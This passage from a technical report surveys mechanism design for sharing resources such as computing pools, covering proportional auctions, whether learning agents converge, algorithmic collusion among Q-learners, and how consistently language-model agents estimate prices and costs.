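Other settings have weaker guarantees. Johari's sequel, subtitled *The Case of Elastic Supply*, shows that the loss can reach about 34 percent of total value minus cost when the operator can supply more at a rising cost. The 3/4 bound also applies only at a Nash equilibrium, and *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to study repeated play. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) proves a guarantee of one half for a broader class of outcomes, in which no agent would do better on average by switching to a single fixed bid. The same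 guarantee holds when agents know only the probabilities of one another's values. If agents also have limited budgets, the guarantee is between 36 and 50 percent of a benchmark that takes the budgets into account.

Johari and Tsitsiklis also looked for a better rule among mechanisms in which each agent sends one number as its bid, all agents pay the same price per unit, and an agent's payoff is concave in its own bid, meaning that each increase in the bid helps less or hurts more than the last. Agents must also be able to request any amount at any price. All such mechanisms divide the resource in proportion to the bids and differ only in the price. Only the Kelly mechanism guarantees 75 percent, and none guarantees more, so a designer who wants a higher guarantee has to give up one of these conditions. If the price rose with the square of the total bid, for instance, the guarantee would fall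 to 66 percent.

### Personal prices

Yang and Hajek drop the common price. The operator still divides the resource in proportion to the bids, but agents no longer pay what they bid. In the simplest version, each agent pays its bid multiplied by the sum of the other agents' bids.

If C = 1 and the bids add up to B, every agent faces a marginal price of B² dollars per unit, whatever its share. Under the Kelly mechanism, the marginal price was higher for larger agents, which is why they reduced their bids. With a common marginal price, all agents buy until their marginal values are equal, and the allocation is the planner's optimum. If an agent raises its bid slightly at equilibrium, its extra payment equals the value that the others lose, as in VCG. Yang and Hajek prove that, under mild conditions, any mechanism with one-number bids, proportional shares and a unique efficient equilibrium must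 give all agents the same marginal price.

But the average price per unit differs between agents. In the example with values 2√x and √x, the agents receive the efficient shares of 0.8 and 0.2, but each pays 0.18 dollars in total, so the first pays 0.22 dollars per unit and the second pays 0.89. In this version, larger buyers always pay less per unit, which might be hard to justify to smaller ones.

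The operator can choose other payment formulas that give the same equilibrium allocation and collect any amount between zero and the shadow price times C. It could in principle cover a known cost exactly, but it would need to know the agents' values to choose the right formula.

Like VCG, the mechanism can also have bad equilibria. In the earlier example, where the first agent values the resource at 2 dollars and the second at 1 dollar, there is an equilibrium in which the first bids 0 and the second bids 2. The second agent gets everything and pays nothing, because its bid is multiplied by zero. The first agent has no reason to bid, since its first unit would cost 4 dollars and is worth only 2. Yang and Hajek call this a bluff. The total value in this equilibrium is half the optimum, and the loss would be greater if the agents' values were further apart.

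Bluffs cannot occur if at least two agents have an infinite marginal value at zero, as they do with the square-root functions, because such agents will buy some of the resource at any price. The operator can also prevent bluffs by placing a small bid of its own, a remedy that Yang and Hajek credit to Maheswaran and Başar. If the operator bids 0.01, the bluffing agent has to pay for what it takes from the operator, at a marginal price of about 4 dollars for something worth 1 dollar to it. It therefore lowers its bid until the marginal price is 1 dollar, and the first agent then enters. The operator keeps less than 1 percent of the resource at the resulting equilibrium.

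Yang and Hajek also describe an adjustment process that avoids bluffs. Each agent starts with a positive bid, then continuously raises it while its marginal value is above the marginal price and lowers it while its marginal value is below, at a rate proportional to the bid. If marginal values fall steadily as shares grow, the bids converge to an efficient equilibrium. The proof assumes that agents don't try to manipulate the process over a longer period.

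Johari and Tsitsiklis show that these payments are a special case of VCG with short messages. The operator publishes a family of functions, such as θ√x, and each agent's bid θ selects one. The operator then runs VCG as if the selected functions were the agents' true value functions. An agent's selected function only needs to match the slope of its true value function at the share it receives. Rayati and Teneketzis later used similar stand-in functions for electricity. The approach also works for networks, but bluffs remain possible unless at least two agents compete actively for every constrained resource.

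### Prices and demands as messages

Letting agents send longer messages can restore the common price. In one mechanism that Yang and Hajek describe, all agents bid for shares, and one agent also names the price that the others pay. That agent's own price depends on the others' bids, and it pays a penalty if the price it named differs from the sum of those bids. If every agent's marginal value is infinite at a zero share, the only equilibrium is efficient and everyone pays the shadow price. The mechanism uses n + 1 numbers for n agents. With n numbers and a common price, the best guarantee under Johari and Tsitsiklis's conditions is 3/4 of the maximum total value.

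Sinha and Anastasopoulos treat all agents alike. Each agent sends the amount it demands and a price for every capacity limit that affects it. For a single limit C, agent i pays

tᵢ = qᵢxᵢ + (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + η · qᵢpᵢ · (C − x₁ − … − xₙ)²,

where pᵢ is the price it proposes, qᵢ is the average of the prices the others propose, and η is a positive constant that the operator chooses. As in Rasouli and Teneketzis's mechanism, the agent trades at a price that others set and pays a penalty for disagreeing with them. The last term penalises a positive price when some of the resource is unused.

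If the proposed prices differed, the agent with the highest one could lower it to the others' average, which would remove its price-gap penalty without increasing the last term. So all prices are equal at equilibrium. If this common price were positive while some of the resource was unused, an agent could gain by lowering its price slightly, because the last term would fall by more than the price-gap penalty rose. Each agent also adjusts its share, by changing its demand, until its marginal value equals the price. These are the conditions for the planner's optimum.

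There is no zero equilibrium here if users always want more of the resource, because at a price of zero they keep increasing their demands while suppliers produce nothing. But the proof assumes that the planner would give every agent a positive amount, which excludes the example with values of 2 dollars and 1 dollar.

When the demands add up to more than the capacity, the operator scales them down. If two agents demand 12 and 8 units of a resource with a capacity of 10, they receive about 6 and 4. This keeps the allocation feasible in every round while the agents are still adjusting their demands. In a network, the operator scales all demands by the same factor until the most overloaded link can carry its traffic. One agent with an exaggerated demand can therefore reduce the allocation of agents that do not use the overloaded link.

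*Market Mechanisms with Non-Price-Taking Agents* (Kakhbod, 2011) instead deters excess demand with a very large penalty. The payments balance at every allocation, but agents that misjudge one another's demands can still request more than the operator can deliver.

The payments in Sinha and Anastasopoulos's basic mechanism leave the operator with a surplus. To balance the budget without changing incentives, the operator pays each agent a refund that depends only on the other agents' messages. This works at equilibrium when the demands fit within capacity. If each limit affects at least five agents, a more complicated refund also balances the budget away from equilibrium, as long as the demands fit within capacity. Five are needed because some of the payments are products of two agents' prices and two other agents' demands, so only a fifth agent can receive them without having influenced them.

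The condition on demands matters because the refund depends on what agents demand, while the payment depends on what they receive. Suppose the capacity is 10 and the equilibrium price is 1 dollar, so the operator collects 10 dollars and refunds 10. If all agents doubled their demands, scaling would leave the allocation unchanged, and the messages would still be an equilibrium. But the refunds would double to 20 dollars, and the operator would lose 10. A group of agents could raise one another's refunds this way, although no agent can raise its own by demanding more.

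*Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2013) applies the same approach to agents that can share part of what they receive. For example, when several users stream the same film, a link carries one copy at the highest quality that any of them requests. Only the largest request in each group counts against capacity, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. The mechanism still implements the planner's optimum at every equilibrium, but it needs one extra signal to balance its budget there.

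### One price and steeper shares

The framework that Caragiannis and colleagues published in June 2026 keeps one-number bids and a common price, and gives up concave payoffs instead. The operator chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and each agent's share is proportional to its bid raised to the power 1/α. The price is the sum of these powers, raised to the power α. Setting α = 1 gives the Kelly mechanism, while setting α = 1/4 makes shares proportional to the fourth powers of the bids.

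A smaller α reduces the incentive to hold back. Under the Kelly mechanism, an agent with two-thirds of the resource pays three times the current price for an additional unit. With α = 1/4, it pays 1.5 times the price. In the two-agent example, the bids at this α are about 0.90 and 0.62, the shares are 0.82 and 0.18, and the total value rises from 1.67 to 1.82.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for any positive α, an equilibrium exists and reaches at least (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the optimum. The equilibrium is unique if values are increasing and differentiable.

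| α | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Two-agent example | Effect of a 10 percent higher bid on an agent's share relative to a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 75.0% | 83.3% | × 1.1 |
| 1/4 | 88.9% | 90.8% | × 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 94.2% | 95.5% | × 2.6 |
| 1/100 | 99.2% | 99.5% | × 13,781 |

Johari and Tsitsiklis had studied the same family of rules in 2009, but only for exponents of 1 and above, where payoffs are concave and the guarantee gets worse as the exponent rises. Below 1, the guarantee can come as close to full efficiency as the operator likes. But as the last column shows, with a very small α almost everything goes to the highest bidder. A small bidding error can then move nearly the whole resource, and agents that are still learning make such errors often.

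The mechanism changes abruptly at α = 0, where it becomes a first-price auction and the highest bidders split the resource equally. Caragiannis and colleagues state that such an auction can lose almost all of the possible value when there are many agents. In their example, each of n agents needs 1/n of the resource and values that amount at 1 dollar. Two agents bid 1 dollar and the rest bid nothing, so the total value is 2 dollars instead of n. But these bids are an equilibrium only if each winner pays its full bid regardless of its share. If winners pay the bid per unit, as in the rest of the framework, a third agent could match the bid, pay 33 cents for a third of the resource, and gain 67 cents.

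Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated agents that learn by Hedge, a rule that gradually shifts them towards the bids that would have done best so far. In one test, one agent valued the resource at between 0.9 and 1 and nine others valued it at no more than 0.1. The average total value was 0.92 with α = 1/10 but only 0.50 under the Kelly mechanism. Since the planner could have obtained at least 0.9, the Kelly result is at most 56 percent of the optimum, well below the 75 percent guaranteed at equilibrium. The agents may have spent many rounds away from equilibrium, or bid steps of 0.01 may have been too coarse for agents with such small values. When all agents drew their values from the same range, the choice of α made little difference.

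### Progressive second-price auctions

In a progressive second-price auction, which Lazar and Semret designed for bandwidth, each agent bids a price per unit and a maximum quantity. The operator serves the highest prices first until the resource runs out. Each agent pays the value that the others lose because it takes part, as measured by their bids. Agents take turns revising their bids. An agent can do no better than to bid its true marginal value at the quantity it requests, and it never has to reveal its whole value function.

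Bidders can bluff here, as in the ordinary second-price auction. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that Semret proved that a mechanism of this type has an approximately efficient equilibrium, but did not establish when all equilibria are efficient.

| Design | Message from each agent | Share of the optimum at equilibrium | Budget | Feasible in every round | Unwanted equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
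| VCG | Whole value function | 100% if truthful | Operator keeps the payments | Yes | Bluffs |
| Kelly | One number | At least 75% | Operator keeps the bids | Yes | None, but the only equilibrium can be inefficient |
| Yang and Hajek | One number | 100% without bluffs | Operator keeps the payments and can vary their size | Yes | Bluffs, unless two agents always want a share or the operator also bids |
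| Sinha and Anastasopoulos | A demand, and a price for each capacity limit | 100% | Balanced if demands fit within capacity | Yes | None, if the planner would give every agent something |
| Caragiannis and colleagues, α = 1/4 | One number | At least 89% | Operator keeps the payments | Yes | None, if values are increasing and differentiable |
| Progressive second-price | A price and a quantity | About 100% if truthful | Operator keeps the payments | Yes | Bluffs |

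*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, January 2026) used this auction to divide the work of avoiding collisions among four small robots. The robots drove at a constant speed and could only steer. When two robots' planned paths would have brought them too close together, a controller calculated the total correction needed, and the two robots bid for one unit of "avoidance credit". A robot that won 70 percent of the credit had to make only 30 percent of the correction.

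Corbin and colleagues programmed each robot to value credit eight times as much after every encounter. Robot 1 met the other three in turn and won 50, 71 and 92 percent of the credit, which are the planner's shares for these value functions. Its total steering correction fell to 3.4 radians, from 5.2 under a standard controller that ignores preferences. The total for all four robots hardly changed, at about 10.7 radians, and robot 4 now did the most steering (3.5 radians). The robots had to bid at the start of each encounter without knowing how much steering it would require. They also followed a fixed bidding procedure, so the experiment did not test whether agents that learn to bid would discover the bluff.

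## Whether learning agents reach the equilibrium

Rasouli and Teneketzis had no procedure for reaching the equilibrium of their mechanism, because an agent could profit by breaking the procedure's rules without the others noticing. To prevent this, a designer would have to reward agents for obeying at every step, with rewards that take the whole future into account. *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) contrasts strategic agents, which follow an algorithm only if the designer gives them a reason to, with the agents in distributed optimisation, which are automata that carry out a fixed algorithm.

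Most of the theory sets that incentive aside and asks whether agents that do follow a simple learning rule end up at the equilibrium.

### Pretending to have higher costs

The computing pool from earlier sections gives an idea of how much an agent can gain by cheating. (All calculations for the pool in this section are this report's own.) At the planner's optimum, B supplies 4 units at 8 dollars and earns 16 dollars. Suppose B follows the learning procedure faithfully but uses a false cost function, with a marginal cost of 2.8 dollars times the amount supplied instead of the true 2. If the procedure works, the agents settle at the planner's optimum for the false costs. B then supplies 3.11 units at 8.71 dollars and earns 17.42 dollars, 9 percent more. Total surplus falls from 126 to about 125 dollars.

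The mechanism pays B at C's price, so B cannot raise its own price within a round. But if B withholds supply, the others raise their prices over many rounds. Nobody can detect this strategy, because a supplier that really had higher costs would send the same messages. Any procedure that finds the optimum for all cost functions and pays the market price has this weakness when there are few agents. The convergence results below therefore apply to agents that use their true costs.

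### Overshooting

Even honest agents may fail to converge to the equilibrium. According to Healy and Mathevet, James Jordan proved in 1986 that any well-behaved mechanism that implements the competitive market allocation for private goods has an unstable Nash equilibrium in at least one economy, even though that economy has only one market equilibrium. The instability holds for a wide class of continuous adjustment processes. Kim extended the result to public goods in 1987.

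A common cause of instability is that several agents correct the same error at once. Healy and Mathevet describe this for a public good whose cost everyone shares equally. If each of the other n − 1 agents asks for one unit more, an agent's best response is to ask for n − 1 units less. When all agents do this at once, the total overshoots in the opposite direction.

The supplier mechanism has the same problem in the pool. Suppose all agents are at the planner's optimum except B, which offers 0.001 units too little. In the next round B returns to 4 units, but each of the others tries to close the gap alone. C offers more, while A is already at full capacity and D's costs are too high, so they propose higher prices to reduce demand. The shortage of 0.001 units becomes a surplus of 0.0026. If all four keep playing best responses to the previous round, small errors change sign and grow by a factor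 of about 2.6 each round.

Smaller adjustments avoid this. In a simple form of gradient learning, each agent changes its price and quantity by a fixed fraction of the slope of its payoff. Near the optimum, errors then shrink toward zero if the fraction is below about 0.007. The limit is this low because the imbalance penalty grows with the square of the price, so a fraction that works at 8 dollars may be too large at 15.

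### Contractive mechanisms

Healy and Mathevet design mechanisms in which best responses cannot overshoot. A mechanism is contractive if, for some number ξ below 1 and any two sets of messages m and m′,

distance between the best responses to m and m′ ≤ ξ · (distance between m and m′).

A designer can check whether a mechanism is contractive by taking each number an agent sends and measuring how much its best value shifts when each of the other agents' numbers changes by one unit. If the sizes of these shifts always add up to less than some fixed number below 1, the mechanism is contractive. It then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and if agents choose their best responses to the previous round's numbers, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round.

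Healy and Mathevet prove convergence for a much larger family of learning rules, which they call adaptive best-response dynamics. Agents may respond to any mixture of recent rounds, or choose at random, provided that they eventually ignore old messages and never move further from the equilibrium than the best response to recent play that is furthest from it. If payoffs are also concave in an agent's own message, the family includes fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the full record of what the others have done.

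Without concavity, an agent that is uncertain about the others' messages may prefer a safe message that is never the best response to any particular message. In one of Healy and Mathevet's examples, each player's best response is half of the other's number, which leads both players to zero. But choosing 1 gives almost as high a payoff as the best response, whatever the other player does. An unsure player therefore chooses 1, and fictitious play may never reach the equilibrium.

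Earlier designers had relied on supermodularity, which means that when one agent raises its message, the others want to raise theirs. Healy and Mathevet show that this is not enough to ensure that learning agents reach the equilibrium. If each of two agents wants to send twice the other's number, the game is supermodular, but any departure from the equilibrium at zero grows until the agents reach the limits of what they may send.

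Their contractive mechanism for private goods asks each agent i for two numbers: a suggested trade rᵢ and a prediction sᵢ about its neighbour. Agent i's actual trade is rᵢ minus the average of the others' suggestions. Its price per unit is

(sᵢ₋₁ + γ · the sum of the others' suggested trades)/δ,

and it pays a penalty of (sᵢ − γrᵢ₊₁)². At equilibrium the predictions are correct, so sᵢ₋₁ equals γrᵢ and everyone faces the same price. The constant γ lies between 1/(n − 1) and 1, so an agent's prediction moves by only a fraction of any change in its neighbour's trade. A large δ keeps price changes small. With five or more agents, an additional term balances the budget in every round. But the model sets no limits on trades, so while the agents are learning, the mechanism could tell one of them to supply more than it has.

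The second number is necessary because, as Healy and Mathevet prove, no smooth mechanism with one number per agent can be contractive and also implement the market allocation for a rich set of preferences. For private goods, such a mechanism cannot implement the market allocation whether or not it is contractive. An agent's message must not affect its own price, and all agents must face the same price whatever they send, so no message can affect the price. This result does not apply to Yang and Hajek's one-number mechanism, because its agents pay different average prices.

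Convergence also depends on what the designer knows. Healy and Mathevet assume quasi-linear payoffs because Jordan's and Kim's results rule out stability for general preferences. They also assume that the slope of every agent's marginal value lies between −η and −1/η for some η. The designer must know η to choose γ and δ. If marginal value were almost flat, a tiny change in price would cause an enormous change in the amount an agent wants, and Healy and Mathevet prove that no contractive mechanism could then implement the market allocation. In the pool, the suppliers' marginal costs rise by 1, 2 or 4 dollars per unit, so any η above 4 would satisfy the assumption for them. A machine with a constant hourly cost would violate it.

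Agents can also converge without contraction. In *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, Cabrales (1996) studied a version of Maskin's general mechanism, in which each agent announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If more than one agent disagrees with the rest, the agent that announced the highest number gets its favourite outcome. Cabrales found that this number contest, which economists had criticised as unnatural, helps learning because disagreement leaves some agent dissatisfied and with a reason to change its message. Agents revise their messages one at a time, and each has some chance of switching to any message that would improve its payoff. Under slightly stronger conditions than Maskin's, they reach a desired outcome with probability one and stay there.

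The process is a random search, though, and the number of possible announcements grows exponentially with the number of agents. Cabrales also examined a mechanism by Abreu and Matsushima that uses a more demanding equilibrium concept. Agents reach its equilibrium but can drift away by switching between messages that give them the same payoff.

### Messages between neighbours

In the mechanisms so far, everyone's messages reach a central operator or all the other agents. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, designed a contractive mechanism in which each agent receives messages only from its neighbours in a network. Every agent reports its own demand and an estimate of every agent's demand. An agent pays a penalty when its estimates differ from what its neighbours report, so information about distant agents spreads one link at a time.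 The only equilibrium is the planner's optimum, and the budget balances there, but not necessarily before the agents reach it.

The simulations had 31 agents with quadratic values, in one network shaped like a tree and another with many random links. The agents responded either to the average of the last ten rounds or to a weighted average that favoured recent rounds. Errors fell exponentially in every case, and faster in the densely linked network and with the weighted average.

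Each agent had to send 32 numbers. To stay contractive, the mechanism also shrinks estimates slightly at each link, by only 0.018 percent for the tree. The contraction argument alone therefore guarantees only very slow progress, and errors might take about 3,800 rounds to halve. The guarantee also requires the designer to know the same bound η that Healy and Mathevet need. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos later shortened the messages for bandwidth allocation, so that their length depends on the number of neighbours rather than the size of the network.

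### Payments from matrix inequalities

In the mechanisms above, the designer invents a payment rule and then proves that it works. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) instead start with a general quadratic payment, write each desired property as a condition on its coefficients, and look for coefficients that satisfy all the conditions. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve.

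Under the resulting payment rule, each agent submits a requested amount and a price. For a single resource, an agent's best price is the average of the others' prices, plus 1/(N − 1) of the amount by which total requests exceed capacity. Requests cannot exceed capacity at equilibrium, because every agent's price would then have to be above the average of the others' prices, which is impossible for the lowest price. If some of the resource were left over, every positive price would have to be below the average of the others, which is impossible for the highest price. So at equilibrium, either requests equal capacity and all prices are the same, or there is enough for everyone and all prices are zero. Unlike the supplier mechanism, this rule gives agents a strong reason to raise their prices from zero when the resource is scarce.

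This direct argument is useful because the published uniqueness proof has a gap. The proof requires a certain matrix to be strictly negative in every direction, but the condition for implementing the optimum makes it zero in the direction where all prices rise together.

Garjani and colleagues also give a learning procedure for agents that observe only noisy samples of their own satisfaction. In each round, the manager announces the totals of all messages, and each agent calculates a cautious best response from its samples and moves part of the way towards it. The number of samples must grow exponentially over the rounds to cancel out the noise. If it grew by about 4 percent a round, as one of their simulation settings implies, an agent would need more than 12 million samples in round 400. Drawing that many is feasible if an agent can simulate its own satisfaction, but not if each sample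 is a real job or journey.

In a test of the procedure, 50 simulated electric vehicles chose routes and charging stations in a model of Sioux Falls with 24 junctions, 76 road segments and six stations. The distance from the planner's optimum fell to one ten-millionth of its initial value within 400 rounds. The payments raised the price of charging at the stations where energy was scarce.

The convergence proof assumes that an update never moves two sets of messages further apart, but the payment rule does not generally meet this condition. Suppose two sets of messages are identical except that all prices are a dollar higher in one. After an update, the prices still differ by about a dollar, and the requests differ too, because agents ask for less at higher prices. The procedure can still converge, as it did in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

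For a shared computing cluster, the more serious problem is that the manager grants every request in full. Total requests fit within capacity at equilibrium, but they can exceed it in any earlier round. A cluster would need a separate rule for those rounds, such as the proportional scaling described in the previous section, and that rule would change the agents' incentives. The proof also assumes that all agents carry out the updates, though they receive no reward for doing so.

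### Learning in the Kelly mechanism

The Kelly mechanism divides the resource in proportion to the bids, so it never allocates more than is available. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* studies agents that bid repeatedly, where agent i values a share x at aᵢ ln x. Such valuations arise when a network operator divides bandwidth among companies that each want to treat their own customers fairly, with aᵢ being the number of customers company i has. Each agent knows its own valuation and sees the total of the others' bids after each round.

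The paper proves that bids converge to the only Nash equilibrium if all agents use the same kind of rule. Under gradient learning, an agent raises its bid when a higher bid would have increased its payoff in the last round and lowers it when a lower bid would have. The steps must shrink over time, but not too quickly. Dual averaging uses the sum of all past payoff slopes instead of only the latest. With suitable step sizes, both are no-regret rules, meaning that the agent's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed bid in hindsight. Best response lacks that guarantee, but it also converges if the smallest permitted bid is high enough.

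In simulations with ten identical agents, the number of rounds they needed to come very close to equilibrium varied widely.

| Learning rule | Rounds to near-equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | 7 |
| Gradient, shrinking steps | 19 |
| Gradient, fixed steps | 240 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 311 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | Not within 3,000 |

For these agents, the proof for best response requires a minimum bid of about 16, but the simulations converged with a minimum of 1. When agents had different values, gradient learning with shrinking steps sometimes took much longer. With 20 agents, it took 1,811 rounds instead of 20.

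Agents did not converge as well when they used different learning rules. When one in ten or eight in ten played best responses and the rest used gradient learning or dual averaging, the bids appeared to settle away from the equilibrium. An agent using any of these rules keeps changing a bid it could improve, unless the bid is at its limit, so the bids were probably still drifting slowly or cycling. When nine in ten played best responses, the remaining agent's bids kept oscillating and its payoff repeatedly dropped well below the equilibrium level. When some agents used gradient learning and the rest used dual averaging, the bids settled if at least two in ten agents used each rule, and oscillated if only one in ten used one of them.

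Average payoffs in all the mixtures were between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the equilibrium average of about 0.655. Companies that train their own agents will probably produce a mixed population, and these results suggest that bids in such a population may never settle, even if average payoffs are close to those at equilibrium. The paper also cites a 2009 result by Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav that applies when each bidder's value is proportional to the share it receives. If all bidders use any no-regret rules, each bidder's average payoff converges to its equilibrium payoff.

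With ten identical agents, the equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism happens to be the planner's optimum, since equal bids give equal shares.

### Escaping the zero equilibrium

The derivation below is this report's own. It estimates how long gradient learners take to move away from the supplier mechanism's zero equilibrium when they start near it.

Suppose that N agents all propose the same small price p and produce nothing, while users demand a − bp. From the price condition in the proof of the mechanism, an agent's payoff rises with its own price at the rate

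2p²(a − bp)b/N.

This slope is zero when p is zero, so agents that start exactly there never move. When p is small, the slope is about (2ab/N)p². If agents raise their prices at a speed equal to the slope, then dp/dt = (2ab/N)p², which means that 1/p falls at the constant rate 2ab/N. Starting from a price p₀, the time needed to escape is therefore about

N/(2ab · p₀).

Half of this time passes before the price doubles. Unequal starting prices make little difference, because the price-gap penalty pulls prices together much faster than their common level rises. Suppliers whose first unit costs almost nothing start producing at once, but at low prices they produce too little to change the result.

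In the pool, N = 4, a = 20 and b = 1, so the escape time is 0.1/p₀. If agents move by 0.005 times the slope each round, which is small enough to be stable near the planner's optimum, the escape takes about 20/p₀ rounds.

| Starting price | Rounds to escape | Most an agent can gain in one round by changing its price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 200 | 0.25 cents |
| 1 cent | 2,000 | 0.000025 cents |
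| 0.1 cents | 20,000 | 0.0000000025 cents |

The last column matters for agents that learn by trial and error. A gradient learner that can calculate its slope exactly will escape eventually, but one that must estimate it from noisy payoffs cannot detect a gain of a fraction of a cent. Agents that play best responses escape sooner, in about 20 rounds from a price of 1 cent, but then overshoot near the optimum.

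Payoffs also fall before they rise as the agents raise their prices from zero. At a common price of 1 dollar, even after the agents have adjusted their quantities as well as they can, supply is about 5 units short of demand and each agent pays an imbalance penalty of about 27 dollars. Each agent still gains by raising its own price, so gradient learners keep raising their prices. But an agent that compares its results with earlier rounds would see that it earned nothing at a price of zero and now loses money, so it might return to that price.

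The operator could remove the zero equilibrium by refusing price proposals below a positive floor. If the floor is below the planner's price, no new equilibrium appears. If all agents proposed the floor price, they would supply less than users demand, and each would gain by raising its price. An equilibrium also can't have some agents at the floor and others above it. If demand equalled or exceeded supply, an agent at the floor with a higher-priced neighbour would gain by raising its price towards the neighbour's. If supply exceeded demand, every price above the floor would need a higher one next to it on the ring, which is impossible for the highest price. The operator only needs to be sure that the floor is below the planner's price, although agents that start at a low floor still face large penalties at first.

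Another remedy is the fixed-weight penalty described earlier, which changes the slope at a price of zero from 0 to 10. Agents would then move away from that price at once.

### Reinforcement learning and collusion

Gradient and best-response learners optimize for one round at a time. Reinforcement learners can also learn how an action affects later rounds, which makes collusion possible.

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term payoff from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. *Q-learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that choose quantities, as the agents do in the quantity game. The firms generally learned to produce less than in the Nash equilibrium, though usually more than a full cartel would. They did so even when they had no way to punish a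 firm that produced more.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues had two Q-learning programs choose among 15 prices, each of which remembered the previous round's prices. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the share of the difference between competitive and cartel profits that the programs captured. The average was between 70 and 90 percent for most settings. In a representative setting, it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior.

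Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found similar behaviour among simulated batteries that buy and sell electricity. They attribute it partly to programs that stop exploring too early, not only to strategies that punish rivals. They found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were learning.

These markets do not use a mechanism that implements the planner's optimum, but the supplier mechanism does not prevent collusion either. If all four agents in the pool propose 12.22 dollars and together supply exactly what users demand at that price, they pay no penalties. A, B and C can then earn cartel profits.

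| | Planner's optimum | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 8.00 | 12.22 |
| Total supply | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| A's profit | 30.0 | 44.4 |
| B's profit | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| C's profit | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Users' gain | 72.0 | 30.2 |
| Total surplus | 126.0 | 108.0 |

This is not an equilibrium of a single round, because each agent would gain by supplying more, but the imbalance penalty keeps that gain small. B could earn at most 0.98 dollars more by breaking the agreement for one round, compared with 3.86 dollars in the quantity game with the same cartel. If the others responded by returning to the planner's optimum for good, B would lose 6.2 dollars in every later round. So B would keep to the agreement if it valued a dollar in the next round at more than about 14 cents today. In the quantity game, where the others would return to the Nash equilibrium, the threshold is 84 cents.

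The zero equilibrium makes collusion even easier. The others could threaten to propose zero in every later round if B broke the agreement. B could then do no better than propose zero too, and it would lose its entire profit. Under this threat, B would keep to the agreement even if it valued a dollar in the next round at only about 4 cents. A price floor would remove this threat, but the others could still threaten to return to the planner's optimum.

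## What the proofs assume about the agents

The simulated learners in the previous section had payoffs that their programmers wrote down. A language-model agent that runs jobs for a company usually has no such formula and must estimate what a unit of computing costs. The proofs also assume that costs are smooth, that each agent works for its owner and acts alone, and that everyone knows demand and capacities. (All calculations for the computing pool and the four-supplier example in this section are this report's own.)

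### Whether the agent has a stable cost function

In the model of Rasouli and Teneketzis, every supplier has one fixed cost function and a quasi-linear payoff, so its dollar values must be consistent with one another. For example, if someone values one flight at 400 dollars and another at 350, and both have the same price, the second must become 50 dollars cheaper before that person is indifferent between them.

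*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' answers fit together in this way. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were given a description of a person's preferences and answered 300 questions 15 times each. Some questions asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and others asked for the price change that would make two offers equally good. For five of the models, no single set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers in any of the nine groups of questions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four groups.

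With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The two kinds of question led to opposite choices in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Ford and colleagues did not test people, who are also inconsistent. The models judged what someone else would pay for travel and housing, not their own computing costs.

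A consistent error does little harm in the computing pool. If B overestimated its marginal cost by 20 percent, the price would settle at 8.40 dollars instead of 8, and total surplus would fall only from 126 to 125.65 dollars. It is a bigger problem if an agent's answers change with the wording of the question. In the supplier mechanism, an agent submits a price and a quantity together. If it works them out from different questions, there may be no message it consistently regards as its best response.

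Models are more consistent when they only have to rank options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models rarely showed preference cycles and never favoured an option that was worse in every respect. But adding a clearly inferior third option often changed how strongly they preferred one of the first two to the other. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list.

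An agent may also not know its costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) they would use on 500 programming tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models tended to underestimate. Even on the same task, an agent's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

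If B believed its costs were half their true level, it would supply 5 units at 7.20 dollars. It would expect to earn 23.50 dollars but would earn 11, compared with 16 at the planner's optimum. If every supplier ran a model with the same bias, their errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

One remedy is to let the operator learn the costs. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) have the operator repeatedly ask each agent to choose between two allocations, estimate its cost function from the answers, and apply VCG to the estimates. They prove bounds on how much an agent can gain by lying and how much an honest agent can lose by taking part. Both bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so reducing either to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many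 questions.

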